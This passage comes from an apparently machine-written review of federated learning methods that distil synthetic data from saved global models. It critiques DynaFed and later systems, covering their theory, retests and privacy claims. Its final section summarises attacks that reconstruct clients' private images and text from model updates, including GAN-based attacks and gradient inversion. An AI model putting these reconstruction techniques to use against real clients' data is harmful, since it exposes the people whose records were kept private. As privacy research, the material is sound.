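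At α = 0.01, FedGen was 0.9 percentage points better than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and no better on CIFAR-100. DynaFed beat FedAvg by 26.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 points on CIFAR-100. FedGen also began to help only late in training, which Pi and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the current model. The generator is poor when that model is poor, which is usually the case in early rounds when data is split unevenly across clients.

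This is suggestive, but the two methods differ in more than their use of the trajectory. FedGen produces embeddings rather than images and changes what the clients do rather than what the server does. Some of DynaFed's advantage might come simply from training the averaged model on a balanced set of images before sending it to the clients.

A better comparison would be with a method that also trains the global model on synthetic images at the server, but makes them from one checkpoint. Zhang, Shen and colleagues published such a method in 2022, which trains an image generator against the global model. Pi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its code wasn't available. Running DynaFed's synthesis with only two saved models would also measure what the rest of the sequence contributes.

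### Whether the images represent everyone's data

Pi and colleagues say the synthetic images approximate the global data distribution, meaning the combined data of all clients. They offer three pieces of evidence.

They first tracked the loss on individual clients' data at α = 0.01. During local training, each client's model quickly reached almost zero loss on its own images. After averaging, the loss on some clients' data rose sharply. Training on the synthetic images brought it down again, and the average loss over all clients' data was low too. The images must therefore contain information about classes that many different clients hold. However, a dataset could lower these losses by rebalancing the classes without otherwise resembling the real data.

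The second test started from a saved model, trained it on different small datasets and measured the cosine distance to the model from five rounds later. After training on the synthetic images, the distance was about half what it was after training on an equally large random sample of real images. This shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the synthetic images are more representative than real ones, because only the synthetic images were fitted to these targets.

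Training a network from scratch on the synthetic images alone is a harder test, because the network starts from weights that the images were never fitted to. Accuracy stayed similar when clients trained for longer or had more uneven data. But judging by the chart's scale, it was below 60%, whereas 100 images distilled from 200 ordinary runs had given 65.3%. A single federated trajectory therefore seems to produce a noticeably worse substitute for the data, although it is good enough to correct a model that clients keep training.

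Pi and colleagues don't suggest replacing the real data with these images, for three reasons. The optimisation is nested, with a training run inside every iteration, and can't be solved perfectly. The synthetic set has to be much smaller than the real one to keep the computation manageable. And the trajectory came from FedAvg, which averages separately trained models, while the server trains on the synthetic images in the ordinary way.

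The earlier regression example with two clients illustrates the third reason. Pooled training would have ended at a slope of 0.75, but FedAvg settled at 0.66. A synthetic point with x² = 5 and y = 0.66x reproduces this federated run exactly, with two training steps per round, so training on it also ends at 0.66. Even perfect trajectory matching therefore copies FedAvg's systematic bias into the synthetic data. It can smooth out the swings caused by sampling different clients, which may have been the bigger problem in DynaFed's experiments, but the reported results don't separate the two effects.

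### The theoretical arguments

Pi and colleagues also argue from theory that training on the synthetic images should resemble training on the real data. If the images reproduce the weight change over each segment, they reason, the gradients on the two datasets must be close. The network's outputs then follow nearly the same differential equation in both cases. A standard lemma says that after time T the two solutions differ by at most

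(ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

where ε is the largest difference between the two rates of change and L measures how strongly the rate depends on the current outputs.

The first step is doubtful, because two datasets can produce the same total change with different gradients along the way. In the regression, the point (1, 6.19) reproduced the first two-step change exactly, but its gradient at w = 0 is −6.19, while that of the real data is −7.67. The clients in the experiments also trained with Adam, which, like AdamW, rescales every gradient, so the recorded changes aren't sums of plain gradients. Pi and colleagues cite the cosine distances above as evidence that the gradients are close, but those distances compare weights after several steps rather than gradients.

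With L = 1, the lemma's bound is 1.7ε at T = 1 but about 22,000ε at T = 10, so it guarantees very little over a long run. The lemma also requires the rate of change to depend only on time and the current outputs. Neural tangent kernel theory justifies this for extremely wide networks, where the effect of a small weight change on the outputs stays almost constant during training, but DynaFed's network had a width of only 128.

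Their second argument is a convergence theorem. It states that the expected loss of the DynaFed model comes within C/T of the best possible loss after T steps, for some constant C. Besides some routine conditions on the noise in clients' gradients, it makes two important assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex and smooth. It has the shape of a bowl whose curvature lies between two positive numbers, μ and L̃, in every direction.
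- At every w, the gradients on the synthetic and the real data differ by at most δ‖∇ℓ(w)‖ + ε, where ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient on the real data and δL̃ is smaller than μ.

Neural networks don't satisfy the first assumption, because their losses have many valleys and flat regions. The second is hard to satisfy even for a bowl-shaped loss. If the loss curves 100 times as much in its steepest direction as in its flattest, the relative error δ has to be below 1%. This bound also has to hold everywhere, whereas DynaFed fits its images only near the path of 20 saved models.

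Even under these assumptions, the stated bound fails when ε is above zero. Suppose a model has one weight, its loss on the real data is ½w², and its loss on the synthetic data is ½(w − 0.1)². The gradients differ by 0.1 everywhere, so the second assumption holds with δ = 0 and ε = 0.1. If training alternates equally between the two losses with shrinking steps, the weight settles at 0.05, halfway between their minima. The real loss then stays 0.00125 above its minimum however long training continues, although the bound, C/T, goes to zero. The proof treats the effect of gradient bias as proportional to the square of the step size, but the effect of a constant bias is proportional to the step size.

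So the theorem supports a weaker claim, that fine-tuning on synthetic data helps as long as the model is far enough from the optimum that errors in the gradients matter little. This fits the rapid early gains, but the case for DynaFed depends on its experiments.

### Which weight changes a small dataset can produce

Nganjimi, Soltan and colleagues (2026) later gave a more general account of what trajectory matching can achieve, in *Geometric Characterisation and Structured Trajectory Surrogates for Clinical Dataset Condensation*. They start from the fact that several steps of plain gradient descent change the weights by a sum of gradients times the learning rate. Training on the synthetic data can therefore only move the weights within the span of the gradients computed on that data. The weight change produced by the real data has a part inside this span and a part at right angles to it.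 Training on the synthetic data can't reproduce the second part, so the squared error is at least that part's squared length.

In linear regression, for example, every gradient is a linear combination of the synthetic inputs, so training on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) never changes the third weight. If the real data changes the weights by (2, 1, 2), the closest the synthetic data can get is (2, 1, 0). The squared error is 4 and the squared length of the real change is 9, so the mismatch, which is the ratio of the two, can't fall below about 0.44.

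For a network, the number of synthetic examples sets the limit less directly, because the gradients change as the weights move. Nganjimi and colleagues prove a conditional result but give no general formula for the dimension of the reachable span. If the gradients from all the segments together span r dimensions, the smallest possible average error is what remains of the recorded weight changes after removing their r strongest directions. A trajectory that moves mostly along a few directions is easier to imitate with a small dataset than one that spreads over many weak ones.

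They measured the unreachable part on records from hospitals in Portsmouth, Oxford and Birmingham. The task was to diagnose COVID-19 from routine measurements at admission. They distilled 500 synthetic patients per class with the difficulty-aligned method of 2023.

| Hospital dataset | Share of the squared weight change out of reach (mean) | Actual mismatch (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 65% | 2.58 |
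| Oxford | 89% | 3.67 |
| Birmingham | 79% | 0.92 |

In Portsmouth and Oxford, the actual mismatch was much larger than the lower bound and well above 1, so training on the synthetic patients typically left the weights further from the target than when they started. In Birmingham, the mismatch was only a little above the bound, but training still moved the weights very little of the way to the target.

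The synthetic patients were still useful. On the Portsmouth data, a model trained on them had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.580, compared with 0.610 for a model trained on all the real data and 0.436 for one trained on the same number of random real patients. A synthetic dataset can therefore train a good model without closely retracing the recorded trajectory, so DynaFed's gains in accuracy don't measure how much of the trajectory's information its images have captured.

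Several later methods try to make the recorded path easier to match. The 2025 survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* describes one that trains the original networks to follow flatter trajectories, one that replaces the erratic path with a more stable linear one, and one that varies the length of the segments. Nganjimi and colleagues discard all the intermediate checkpoints. They join the initial and final weights by a smooth curve with one adjustable control point, so all the changes along it lie in two dimensions. This cut the unreachable share to 33% in Portsmouth, 59% in Oxford and 63% in Birmingham, and raised the Portsmouth score to 0.609.

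They also checked whether the improvement came from better synthetic patients or from the smoother path. When they measured the same synthetic patients against raw training paths, the unreachable share rose again, to 54%, 89% and 84%. Much of a raw path therefore appears to consist of changes that training on a small dataset can't reproduce and doesn't need to.

A federated server couldn't fit such a curve, because choosing the control point requires the real data. But it could use a straight line between two saved models, which Nganjimi and colleagues found to be a strong baseline. The first and last checkpoints of a run may therefore be enough to make useful synthetic data, at least if there are many runs (they used 50). DynaFed already does some smoothing by averaging each target with two intermediate models.

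The synthetic images also have less to match in a single federated run than in 50 or 200 ordinary runs. Twenty saved models contain at most 19 linearly independent weight changes, so the images have fewer directions to imitate. But fewer directions also provide less information for synthesising the images, and even one change can lie largely outside the reachable span. Nganjimi and colleagues studied only ordinary training, so their percentages don't apply to DynaFed.

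Their warning about rare cases probably does apply here. A weak direction in the trajectory may represent an uncommon condition or a small group of patients, and a method that keeps only the strongest directions can lose it. In a federation, this could happen to a class that only one or two clients hold, and average accuracy would barely change.

### The privacy argument

Pi and colleagues state that DynaFed raises no privacy concerns, and give four reasons.

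The paper's first argument is that DynaFed uses only the global models, which every FedAvg server already has. The server computes the synthetic images from those models and random noise, so the argument does show that the images can't contain any information about the clients that the models didn't already contain. But it doesn't show that this information is harmless. Using only the global models also means that the server can make the images even if individual uploads are hidden from it.

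They also point out that the images stay on the server. This keeps them from other clients, although in many federations the server is the party that clients trust least. Other clients still receive global models that the server has trained on the images. A client that took part in 40% of rounds would hold about 8 of the first 20 global models and could attempt its own synthesis from them. If the operator later published the images as anonymous data, people who had never seen the global models would get information from the images.

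The third reason is that the trajectory mixes information from all clients, unlike the individual updates that most reconstruction attacks use. Mixing helps when many clients hold similar data, but much less when only one client has examples of some class, because anything the synthesised images contain about that class must then come from that client. This is most likely when data is spread unevenly across clients, which is also when DynaFed works best.

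Finally, Pi and colleagues compare DynaFed to other dataset distillation, which aims for informative images rather than realistic ones, and cite earlier work on its privacy benefits. Their own evidence is a set of pictures showing synthetic images for three CIFAR-10 classes at successive stages of the optimisation. Noise gradually turns into patterns that are still unrecognisable, and they conclude that no client-specific information can be observed. The pictures rule out obvious copies of photographs, but membership tests are a better check because unrecognisable data can still reveal someone, as the three ages showed.

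Trajectory matching can produce recognisable images. With one image per class, Cazenavette and colleagues obtained abstract but identifiable images, and with ten per class the images showed different types of cars and horses in different poses. Their method drew on 200 training runs and started from real photographs, so some of the detail may have been left over from the photographs. Still, it would be risky to assume that a server with a longer or cleaner trajectory would also produce meaningless patterns.

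DynaFed does avoid one risk by starting from noise, since no real photograph can survive the optimisation. Nganjimi and colleagues found that, for intensive-care records, random starting points worked nearly as well as real ones. They note that starting from random data makes the synthetic data less directly dependent on individual patients, but does not formally guarantee privacy. They think sharing such data safely would require differential privacy.

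## Later federated systems that synthesise data from saved models

DynaFed trains the global model on its synthetic images in every round, so errors in the images directly affect the model. Later systems also run trajectory matching inside a federation, but most use the synthetic data in a more limited way, such as to guide the clients' training or check the models they return. One system instead trains the global model only on synthetic data.

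### Forecasting the next global model

FedPTR uses synthetic data to predict where the global model is heading. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Projected Trajectory Regularization*, have each client do the matching itself. The client takes the current global model and one from a few rounds earlier, and adjusts a small synthetic dataset until training on it leads from the earlier model to the current one. It then trains the current model for five more steps on the same data, which gives a forecast w̃ of the next global model. Finally, the client trains on its own data with a penalty for moving away from the forecast:

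ℓ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w̃‖²

An older method, FedProx, uses the same penalty with the current global model in place of w̃, so it only keeps clients from moving far from that model. FedPTR pulls them in the direction that all clients' data has recently moved the model.

Each client's synthetic images start as copies of its own photographs for the classes it holds, and as noise for the rest. Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which the server does the matching, starting entirely from noise, and sends the clients only the forecast. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.01 and all ten clients taking part in every round, the client version reached 69.04% accuracy and the server version 68.16%, compared with 62.29% for FedDyn, the best rival method, and 55.43% for FedAvg. When only half the clients took part in each round, the client version led FedDyn by just 0.14 percentage points and the server version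 fell behind it.

Ten synthetic images in total, one per class, were enough to reach 65.83%, and a dataset that the clients synthesised once and never updated still beat FedDyn.

A dataset that reproduces the last stretch of training can still forecast the next stretch badly, as the point (1, 6.19) did in the earlier regression. FedPTR may avoid some of this because each synthesis starts from the previous round's dataset, which earlier stretches have shaped. Chen and colleagues checked the forecasts of one randomly chosen client on CIFAR-100. Throughout training, the direction of the forecasts agreed with the global update better than the client's own update did, although the agreement weakened in later rounds.

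Their convergence theorem also treats errors in the synthetic data more carefully than DynaFed's does. The bound contains a term proportional to η²σ², where η is the learning rate of the forecast and σ is an upper bound on the distance between the synthetic and real gradients. This term disappears only if η shrinks towards zero, which makes the forecast approach the current global model.

### Replacing averaging with synthetic images

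*Unlocking the Potential of Federated Learning* (Jia, Vahidian and colleagues, 2023) drops averaging. In its system, FedDGM, the server matches each client's update separately. The server has both the model it sent to the client and the model the client returned, so it searches for images on which training leads from the first to the second. It does this for every client in every round, pools all the images and trains the global model on them for 1,000 passes.

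The global model learns from the clients' models only through the images, so its architecture can differ from theirs. In the experiments, clients trained a small convolutional network while the server could train a larger one, such as a ResNet. The server also trained a copy of the small network on the same images and sent it to the clients for the next round.

Jia and colleagues expected a search that starts from random pixels to give poor images, so they used StyleGAN-XL, a pretrained generator that turns random numbers into a picture. The server leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the values at one of its intermediate layers. Searching at an early layer keeps the images realistic, while a later layer gives the search more freedom.

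On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and α = 0.01, FedDGM averaged 63.4% accuracy over four global architectures, compared with 20.4% for FedAvg. FedDM, in which clients distil their own data and upload it, averaged 45.3%. With much more even data (α = 0.9), FedDGM scored 67.5%, FedAvg 63.3% and FedDM 66.0%. On larger images of ten kinds of fruit from ImageNet, FedDGM reached 49.5% at α = 0.01, compared with 19.3% for FedAvg.

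These results don't show how much of the information came from the clients. Jia and colleagues show images of trucks that the server distilled from the model of a client with no trucks. They explain that the global model this client received already contained information about trucks from other clients. This is possible, but a generator trained on photographs of trucks could also have supplied it. The comparison with FedDM doesn't separate the two sources either, because FedDM has no generator and also uses a different matching method.

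### Detecting poisoned models

A malicious client can send back a model that damages the global one or plants a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. A server with some data of its own could test each returned model before averaging, but it normally has none. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, which synthesises a test set of 100 examples from the first 25 or 30 global models.

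Attackers could corrupt those early models too. During the recording phase, the server therefore groups the returned models by their weights and averages only the largest group, because it assumes that most clients are honest. It then adjusts the synthetic examples and their labels to match pairs of global models 15 rounds apart. The published algorithm does not specify starting values for the examples or labels.

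From then on, the server computes the loss of every client's model on the synthetic data and applies one of two rules:

- **Median rule (SafeFL-ML).** The server accepts a model if its loss is no higher than the median and gives models with lower loss more weight in the average.
- **Clustering rule (SafeFL-CL).** The server groups the losses with a clustering algorithm called mean-shift, accepts the largest group and averages it in the usual way.

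In the formula for the median rule, model i has weight

rᵢ = (1/lᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/lⱼ)

where lᵢ is its loss. As printed, the sum runs over all clients, including the rejected ones, so the accepted weights add up to less than one. With losses of 1, 1, 4 and 4, the two accepted models would get 0.4 each, and the new global model would shrink by a fifth. The sum should presumably cover only accepted clients.

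Dou and colleagues tested both rules with 30% malicious clients who knew every other client's model and the server's aggregation rule. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. The Trim and adaptive attacks are designed to lower overall accuracy, while the others plant backdoors.

| Attack | Median rule: attackers missed | Median rule: honest clients rejected | Clustering rule: attackers missed | Clustering rule: honest clients rejected |
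|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 3% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Scaling | 3% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 11% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trim + distributed backdoor | 7% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Scaling + distributed backdoor | 4% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Adaptive | 20% | 7% | 3% | 6% |

The published table swaps the two error rates, but its accuracy figures fit only the reading used here. For example, it lists a rival detector on another dataset with a false-positive rate of 100%, a false-negative rate of zero and an accuracy of 70%. A false-positive rate of 100% would mean the detector had wrongly flagged all 70 honest clients out of 100, which would have made its accuracy 30%.

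The median rule's results have a more serious problem, because the rule rejects half of all clients in every round, as Dou and colleagues point out. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it must reject at least 20 of the 70 honest ones, or 29%, but the highest such rate in the table is 13%. With no attackers, it should classify only half the clients correctly, yet the reported accuracy is 94%. Unless many clients had exactly equal losses, the rule as described can't have produced these numbers.

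The clustering rule has no such contradiction. Against the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, it classified 95% of clients correctly, while none of the seven other detectors classified more than 85% correctly.

The synthetic data only has to give honest and malicious models different losses, and Dou and colleagues emphasise that it need not copy the clients' distribution. SafeFL's success is therefore weak evidence that the trajectory reveals what the clients' data looks like. An honest client with unusual data could also have a high loss, so the method is riskier when clients differ a lot. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, half of each class went to one group of clients and the other groups shared the rest, a much milder skew than α = 0.01.

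### Correcting unfairness between groups

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, use synthetic records to make a model treat groups of people more equally. Their system, EquFL, saves global models during the first half of training and synthesises 1,000 records from them, which stay on the server. The records include sensitive attributes such as sex. In every later round, the server measures how unfairly the global model treats the synthetic people and adds a correction to the clients' averaged update g:

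wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(g + γg₀)

Here g₀ is the gradient of the unfairness measure on the synthetic records, and γ sets the strength of the correction.

One such measure, equalised odds, compares how often the model predicts a positive outcome for each group among people with the same true outcome, and takes the largest gap. If the model correctly classifies 80% of high-earning men but 70% of high-earning women, the gap for high earners is 10 percentage points. A count of predictions has no useful gradient, so the server instead uses the difference in average loss between the groups. Another measure, demographic parity, compares the groups' rates of positive predictions regardless of the true outcome.

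Yu and colleagues tested EquFL on US census data, with one client for each state and one for Puerto Rico. For income prediction, correcting for equalised odds reduced the gap between the sexes from 6.1 to 3.4 points. In a separate run, correcting for demographic parity reduced that gap from 9.3 to 2.7 points. The improvements for race were much smaller, from 34.0 to 29.8 and from 20.8 to 18.6 points. (The paper's text credits the race data with the larger improvements, but its results table has them under sex.)

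Some of this improvement may not depend on the trajectory. Yu and colleagues included two baselines, Gaussian and Uniform, named after the random distributions they use. Uniform reduced the two gaps between the sexes by 27% and 32%, compared with 45% and 72% for EquFL, but it increased the demographic-parity gap for race by 48%. The trajectory therefore appears to make the correction more reliable as well as stronger.

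EquFL also worked better with the first 30 global models than with 30 from randomly chosen rounds, which is consistent with the choice of early checkpoints in DynaFed. Yu and colleagues report that the server synthesises the data with a different network architecture from the clients'. This is puzzling because matching starts from saved global weights and compares weights one by one, which normally requires identical architectures.

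They also prove that EquFL converges to the same optimum as FedAvg, but the proof assumes strong convexity, which neural networks lack. It also assumes that γ shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the fairness correction approaches zero. The experiments kept γ at 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the version that produced these results.

### Estimating a shared gradient direction

*Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedSynSAM, which sends the synthetic data to the clients. It is designed for federations that compress updates to save bandwidth. Clients may round each number in an update to a few bits, or send only the largest 10% or 25% of the numbers. The resulting errors leave the global model slightly away from its best weights, which matters more if the loss rises steeply around them.

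Take two models with one weight each, whose losses are ½w² and 50w². Both losses are zero at w = 0, but an error of 0.1 raises the first to 0.005 and the second to 0.5. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions like the first. Each step climbs a short distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

w̃ = w + ρ∇ℓ(w)/‖∇ℓ(w)‖

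w ← w − η∇ℓ(w̃)

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) climbs a distance ρ from the current weights towards higher loss and computes the gradient for the training step there. In a federation, the climb should follow the gradient on all clients' data, but each client can compute only its own. FedSynSAM estimates the global gradient with synthetic data, which the server makes by matching pairs of global models from the first 30 rounds and sends to all clients. Each client climbs along a mixture of its own gradient (90%) and the synthetic one (10%). Errors in the synthetic data can do little harm, because they only change where the client computes the gradient for the training step, which still comes from real data.

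The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, all taking part in every round. FedSAM is ordinary SAM with each client's own gradient.

| Data split | Compression | FedAvg | FedSAM | FedSynSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 4-bit | 75.00% | 75.24% | 75.49% |
| α = 0.01 | Largest 10% | 66.79% | 67.31% | 68.79% |
| One class per client | 4-bit | 68.55% | 70.40% | 71.56% |
| One class per client | Largest 10% | 57.50% | 57.78% | 63.60% |

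The gains range from half a point to six points and are larger when compression is severe or each client has only one class. SAM computes two gradients per step, so Gu and colleagues also compared FedSynSAM with FedAvg at equal computation, giving FedSynSAM half as many steps. FedSynSAM still led by about three points with one class per client and 4-bit updates. With 50 clients, α = 0.01 and only the largest 10% of each update kept, the two were practically equal, at 67.16% and 67.11%.

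Their measurements suggest that compression affects sharpness much less than uneven data does. On FashionMNIST, curvature in the steepest direction was 7.56 with evenly spread data and no compression. 4-bit rounding raised it to 8.82, while uneven data (α = 0.01) raised it to 17.04 without compression.

### A failed retest of DynaFed

Gu and colleagues also ran DynaFed as a baseline, and it did much worse than plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.01, ten clients and 4-bit updates, DynaFed scored 47.34% and FedAvg 75.00%. It also scored below FedAvg in all the other comparisons, which covered three datasets, three ways of dividing the data and four kinds of compression. In Pi and colleagues' original experiment, DynaFed had been 26 points ahead. The two set-ups were very different:

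| | Original (2022) | Retest (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 80, with 40% in each round | 10, all in every round |
| Rounds | 200 | 1,000 |
| Local training per round | One pass over the client's data | Ten batches of 128 images |
| Clients' optimiser | Adam | Gradient descent with a tuned learning rate |
| Compression | None mentioned | 4-bit |
| Synthetic images | 150 | 200 in FedSynSAM |
| FedAvg | 39.30% | 75.00% |
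| DynaFed | 65.53% | 47.34% |

FedAvg's score rose 36 points between the two experiments, while DynaFed's fell 18. FedAvg's rise is unsurprising, since it had five times as many rounds and every client took part in each. FedAvg reached 75%, so it would have beaten DynaFed even if DynaFed had repeated its original score.

FedAvg's accuracy on this benchmark varies enormously between papers, although they all use CIFAR-10 with α = 0.01 and a convolutional network:

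| Experiment | Local training per round | FedAvg | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 20 passes | 14.3% | 66.1% (FedDGM) |
| Pi and colleagues | 1 pass | 39.30% | 65.53% (DynaFed) |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 pass | 55.43% | 69.04% (FedPTR) |
| Gu and colleagues | 10 batches | 75.00% | 75.49% (FedSynSAM) |

FedAvg's scores span 61 points, while the methods with synthetic data span only 10, so the size of the reported gain depends mostly on how badly FedAvg does. Long local training probably explains much of the variation, because it lets the clients' models drift further apart before the server averages them. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, an average client processed about 100,000 images per round, counting repeats, compared with 1,280 in Gu and colleagues'. The same α can also describe different splits. Chen and colleagues skipped α = 0.01 with 40 clients on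 CIFAR-10 because their way of dividing the data would have left some clients with none, while Pi and colleagues used 80 clients.

DynaFed's own drop is harder to explain, and Gu and colleagues didn't test any cause. Compression probably wasn't the cause, because DynaFed still scored only 47.45% with 8-bit updates, which barely affected FedAvg. FedSynSAM also synthesised its data from compressed models and did well. A larger synthetic set shouldn't have hurt either, since Pi and colleagues found that more images helped slightly. The change of optimiser may have mattered, because the clients' optimiser shapes the trajectory that the images have to match.

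Another possibility is that the images limit a model once it is more accurate than a model trained on them alone. They come from the early rounds and never change, and a network that Pi and colleagues trained only on such images stayed below 60% accuracy. Training a 75% model on them in every round could plausibly make it worse. However, Pi and colleagues' results at α = 0.16 count against a simple version of this explanation, because FedAvg reached 69.74% there and DynaFed still improved on it by five points.

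The retest may also have trained too heavily on the synthetic images. Gu and colleagues describe DynaFed as relying solely on synthetic data, but in the original method the server trains the averaged model only briefly on the images. Their results are consistent with heavy training. At α = 0.01 with ten clients, FedAvg's accuracy ranged from 66.79% to 75.00% across the four kinds of compression, while DynaFed's stayed between 46.56% and 47.45%. If the clients' compressed updates had contributed much to the final model, DynaFed's accuracy should have varied more. Repeating the experiment with fewer training steps on the images would test this.

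Until someone does, the retest is weak evidence against DynaFed as Pi and colleagues designed it. It is better evidence that the method doesn't improve every federation with uneven data, and that its settings must be chosen carefully when plain averaging already works well.

### Information from the trajectory or from a generator

FedSynSAM's results on CIFAR-10 raise the same question as FedDGM's trucks, because its synthetic images start as StyleGAN samples. The server adjusts them for only 200 iterations, compared with 1,000 for DynaFed's images, which start from noise. With one class per client and 4-bit updates, accuracy was almost the same whether the server recorded 20 rounds of the trajectory (71.51%) or 200 (71.58%). This could mean that the first 20 rounds contain all the useful information, or that most of the benefit comes from the StyleGAN samples themselves. Sending clients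 the unadjusted samples would distinguish the two explanations.

The FashionMNIST results are cleaner evidence, because FedSynSAM's images start from random noise there. With one class per client and only the largest 10% of each update, FedSynSAM scored 79.64%, compared with 75.85% for FedSAM and 72.84% for FedAvg. The server version of FedPTR also starts from noise, and it beat FedAvg by nearly 13 points on CIFAR-10. So the trajectory alone contains useful information about other clients' data. FedPTR's client version, which starts partly from real photographs, scored less than a point higher than the server version at α = 0.01 and slightly lower at α = 0.04.

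A pretrained generator effectively brings in outside data, whereas Pi and colleagues presented DynaFed's independence from such data as one of its main advantages. Using a generator can be sensible for everyday photographs, but a suitable one may not exist for more specialised images, such as a rare type of medical scan. It also makes privacy harder to judge by eye, because a realistic image of a truck may come entirely from the generator and reveal nothing about any client.

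### Who receives the synthetic data

Pi and colleagues argued that DynaFed protects privacy partly because the synthetic images stay on the server. FedSynSAM lacks this safeguard because it sends its synthetic images to every client. Gu and colleagues point out that the synthesis uses only global models, which the clients receive anyway. This is a good argument when every client takes part in every round, and FedPTR's clients do synthesise data for themselves. The argument is weaker when only some clients take part in each round. In the experiments with 50 clients and 20% participation, a client would receive about 6 of the 30 recorded models, but the synthetic data it gets draws on all 30.

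FedDGM keeps its images on the server, but it can't work with secure aggregation, which hides individual uploads. This is because it produces a separate set of images for each client, whereas DynaFed matches only global models, in which many clients' data is mixed. SafeFL can't work with secure aggregation either, because it has to test each client's model. FedDGM's images are only meant to be useful for training, but the two models it matches, one from before and one from after a single client's training, are also what an attacker would use to search for that client's actual photographs.

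## Recovering clients' individual examples from their weight updates

DynaFed's synthetic images only had to move the model in the right direction, and they looked nothing like the clients' photographs. An attacker who wants the photographs has a much better chance with one client's update than with the average of the clients' updates. In DynaFed's CIFAR-10 experiment, about 32 clients took part in each round, with an average of 625 images each, so the change in the global model depended on about 20,000 images and each client's update on only 625. Both contain the same number of values, so a single client's update gives far more evidence about each image. An attacker who recovers an image from it also learns which client held that image.

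*Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) notes that a FedAvg server also knows how many examples each client has, because clients report this number for the weighted average.

### Typical images of a class

A participating client sees only global models, but these can be enough to show what another client's data looks like. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, demonstrated this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another judges whether they look real. Their attacker uses the shared model as the judge. Suppose only the victim has images of the digit 3. In each round, the attacker does three things:

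1. It downloads the current model and adjusts the generator until the model classifies the generated images as 3s.
2. It labels these fake 3s as a different class and trains its local model on them.
3. It uploads the resulting weights.

The victim's next update then has to teach the model to separate real 3s from the fakes, which makes the model a stricter judge.

In one experiment by Hitaj and colleagues, 40 clients each held photographs of a different person, and an attacker with no data of its own generated faces that resembled those people. The researchers judged the results by eye. On handwritten digits, the generator began to produce good images once the model's accuracy reached 80%. The attack also worked without the false labels, but it produced less clear digits.

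The generated images aren't copies of training images. They reveal a lot when all the images in a class look alike, such as when they all show one person's face, but for a class like horses the attacker gets a generic horse.

*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya et al., 2019) studies an attacker who can't see the model's weights. The attacker sends the same 100 images to a classifier before and after its owner updates it with new data, and records how the predicted probabilities change. To interpret the changes, the attacker trains a copy of the classifier on similar data, makes 10,000 updated versions of the copy with known examples, and trains another network to infer those examples from the changes in the copy's predictions.

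When the owner updated a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single image, the attack identified its class 96% of the time. The reconstructed image had less than half the squared error of a random image from the same class. With 100 new images, the attack identified the most common class only 29% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The reconstructions often had the right general appearance, such as a blurry aeroplane against a blue background, but on handwritten digits they were only 5.5% better than the average picture of the right digit. So this attack recovers something close to an individual example only when the update uses very few examples.

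### Gradient inversion

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced a general way to recover near-exact copies. The attacker has the model's weights w and the gradient g that a client computed on its private data. It starts with a random input x̂ and a random label ŷ, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to reduce

‖∇ℓ(w; x̂, ŷ) − g‖²

If the two gradients match, x̂ is probably close to the private input. This kind of search is called gradient inversion. The server only needs to observe, so it can follow the training protocol exactly and the client will notice nothing.

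The mean squared error was below 0.03 on four image datasets with pixel values between 0 and 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack that used a GAN. The method also worked on text. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the attacker can search for embeddings and look up the nearest words. Zhu, Liu and Han recovered three sentences from a conference website almost word for word, using the gradients of BERT, an early language model.

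These conditions favoured the attacker. The networks had random weights, as at the start of training. The attack requires second derivatives, so the researchers replaced the ReLU functions in the image classifier, a ResNet, with smoother ones and removed its strides (steps that shrink the image inside the network).

**Batch size.** Larger batches are harder to recover because the gradient averages over all their examples. In the earlier regression with a slope and an intercept, the two numbers in a gradient determined one example (x and y), but they can't determine the four numbers in two examples. Neural networks have many more weights, but they can run into the same limit. *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with 50,000 weights and a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, which contain about 400,000 pixel values.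 The examples in a batch also have no fixed order. Zhu, Liu and Han suspect this is why their search became very slow for batches, and they sped it up by adjusting one image at a time.

**Labels.** The original search often ended with the wrong labels. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that for a single example, the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient for the last layer's bias (a constant added to each class's score) is each class's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second is correct, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and only the correct class has a negative value.

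For a batch, the same gradient is the average predicted probability of a class minus the share of examples in that class. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%. If the gradient for one class is −0.2, about 30% of the batch belongs to that class. The attacker has to estimate the average probabilities, which is harder when they change during local training.

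**Image priors.** Many different images can have similar gradients, so attackers add assumptions about what images look like. A version of the search that Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2020 minimises

1 − cos(∇ℓ(w; x̂), g) + λ TV(x̂)

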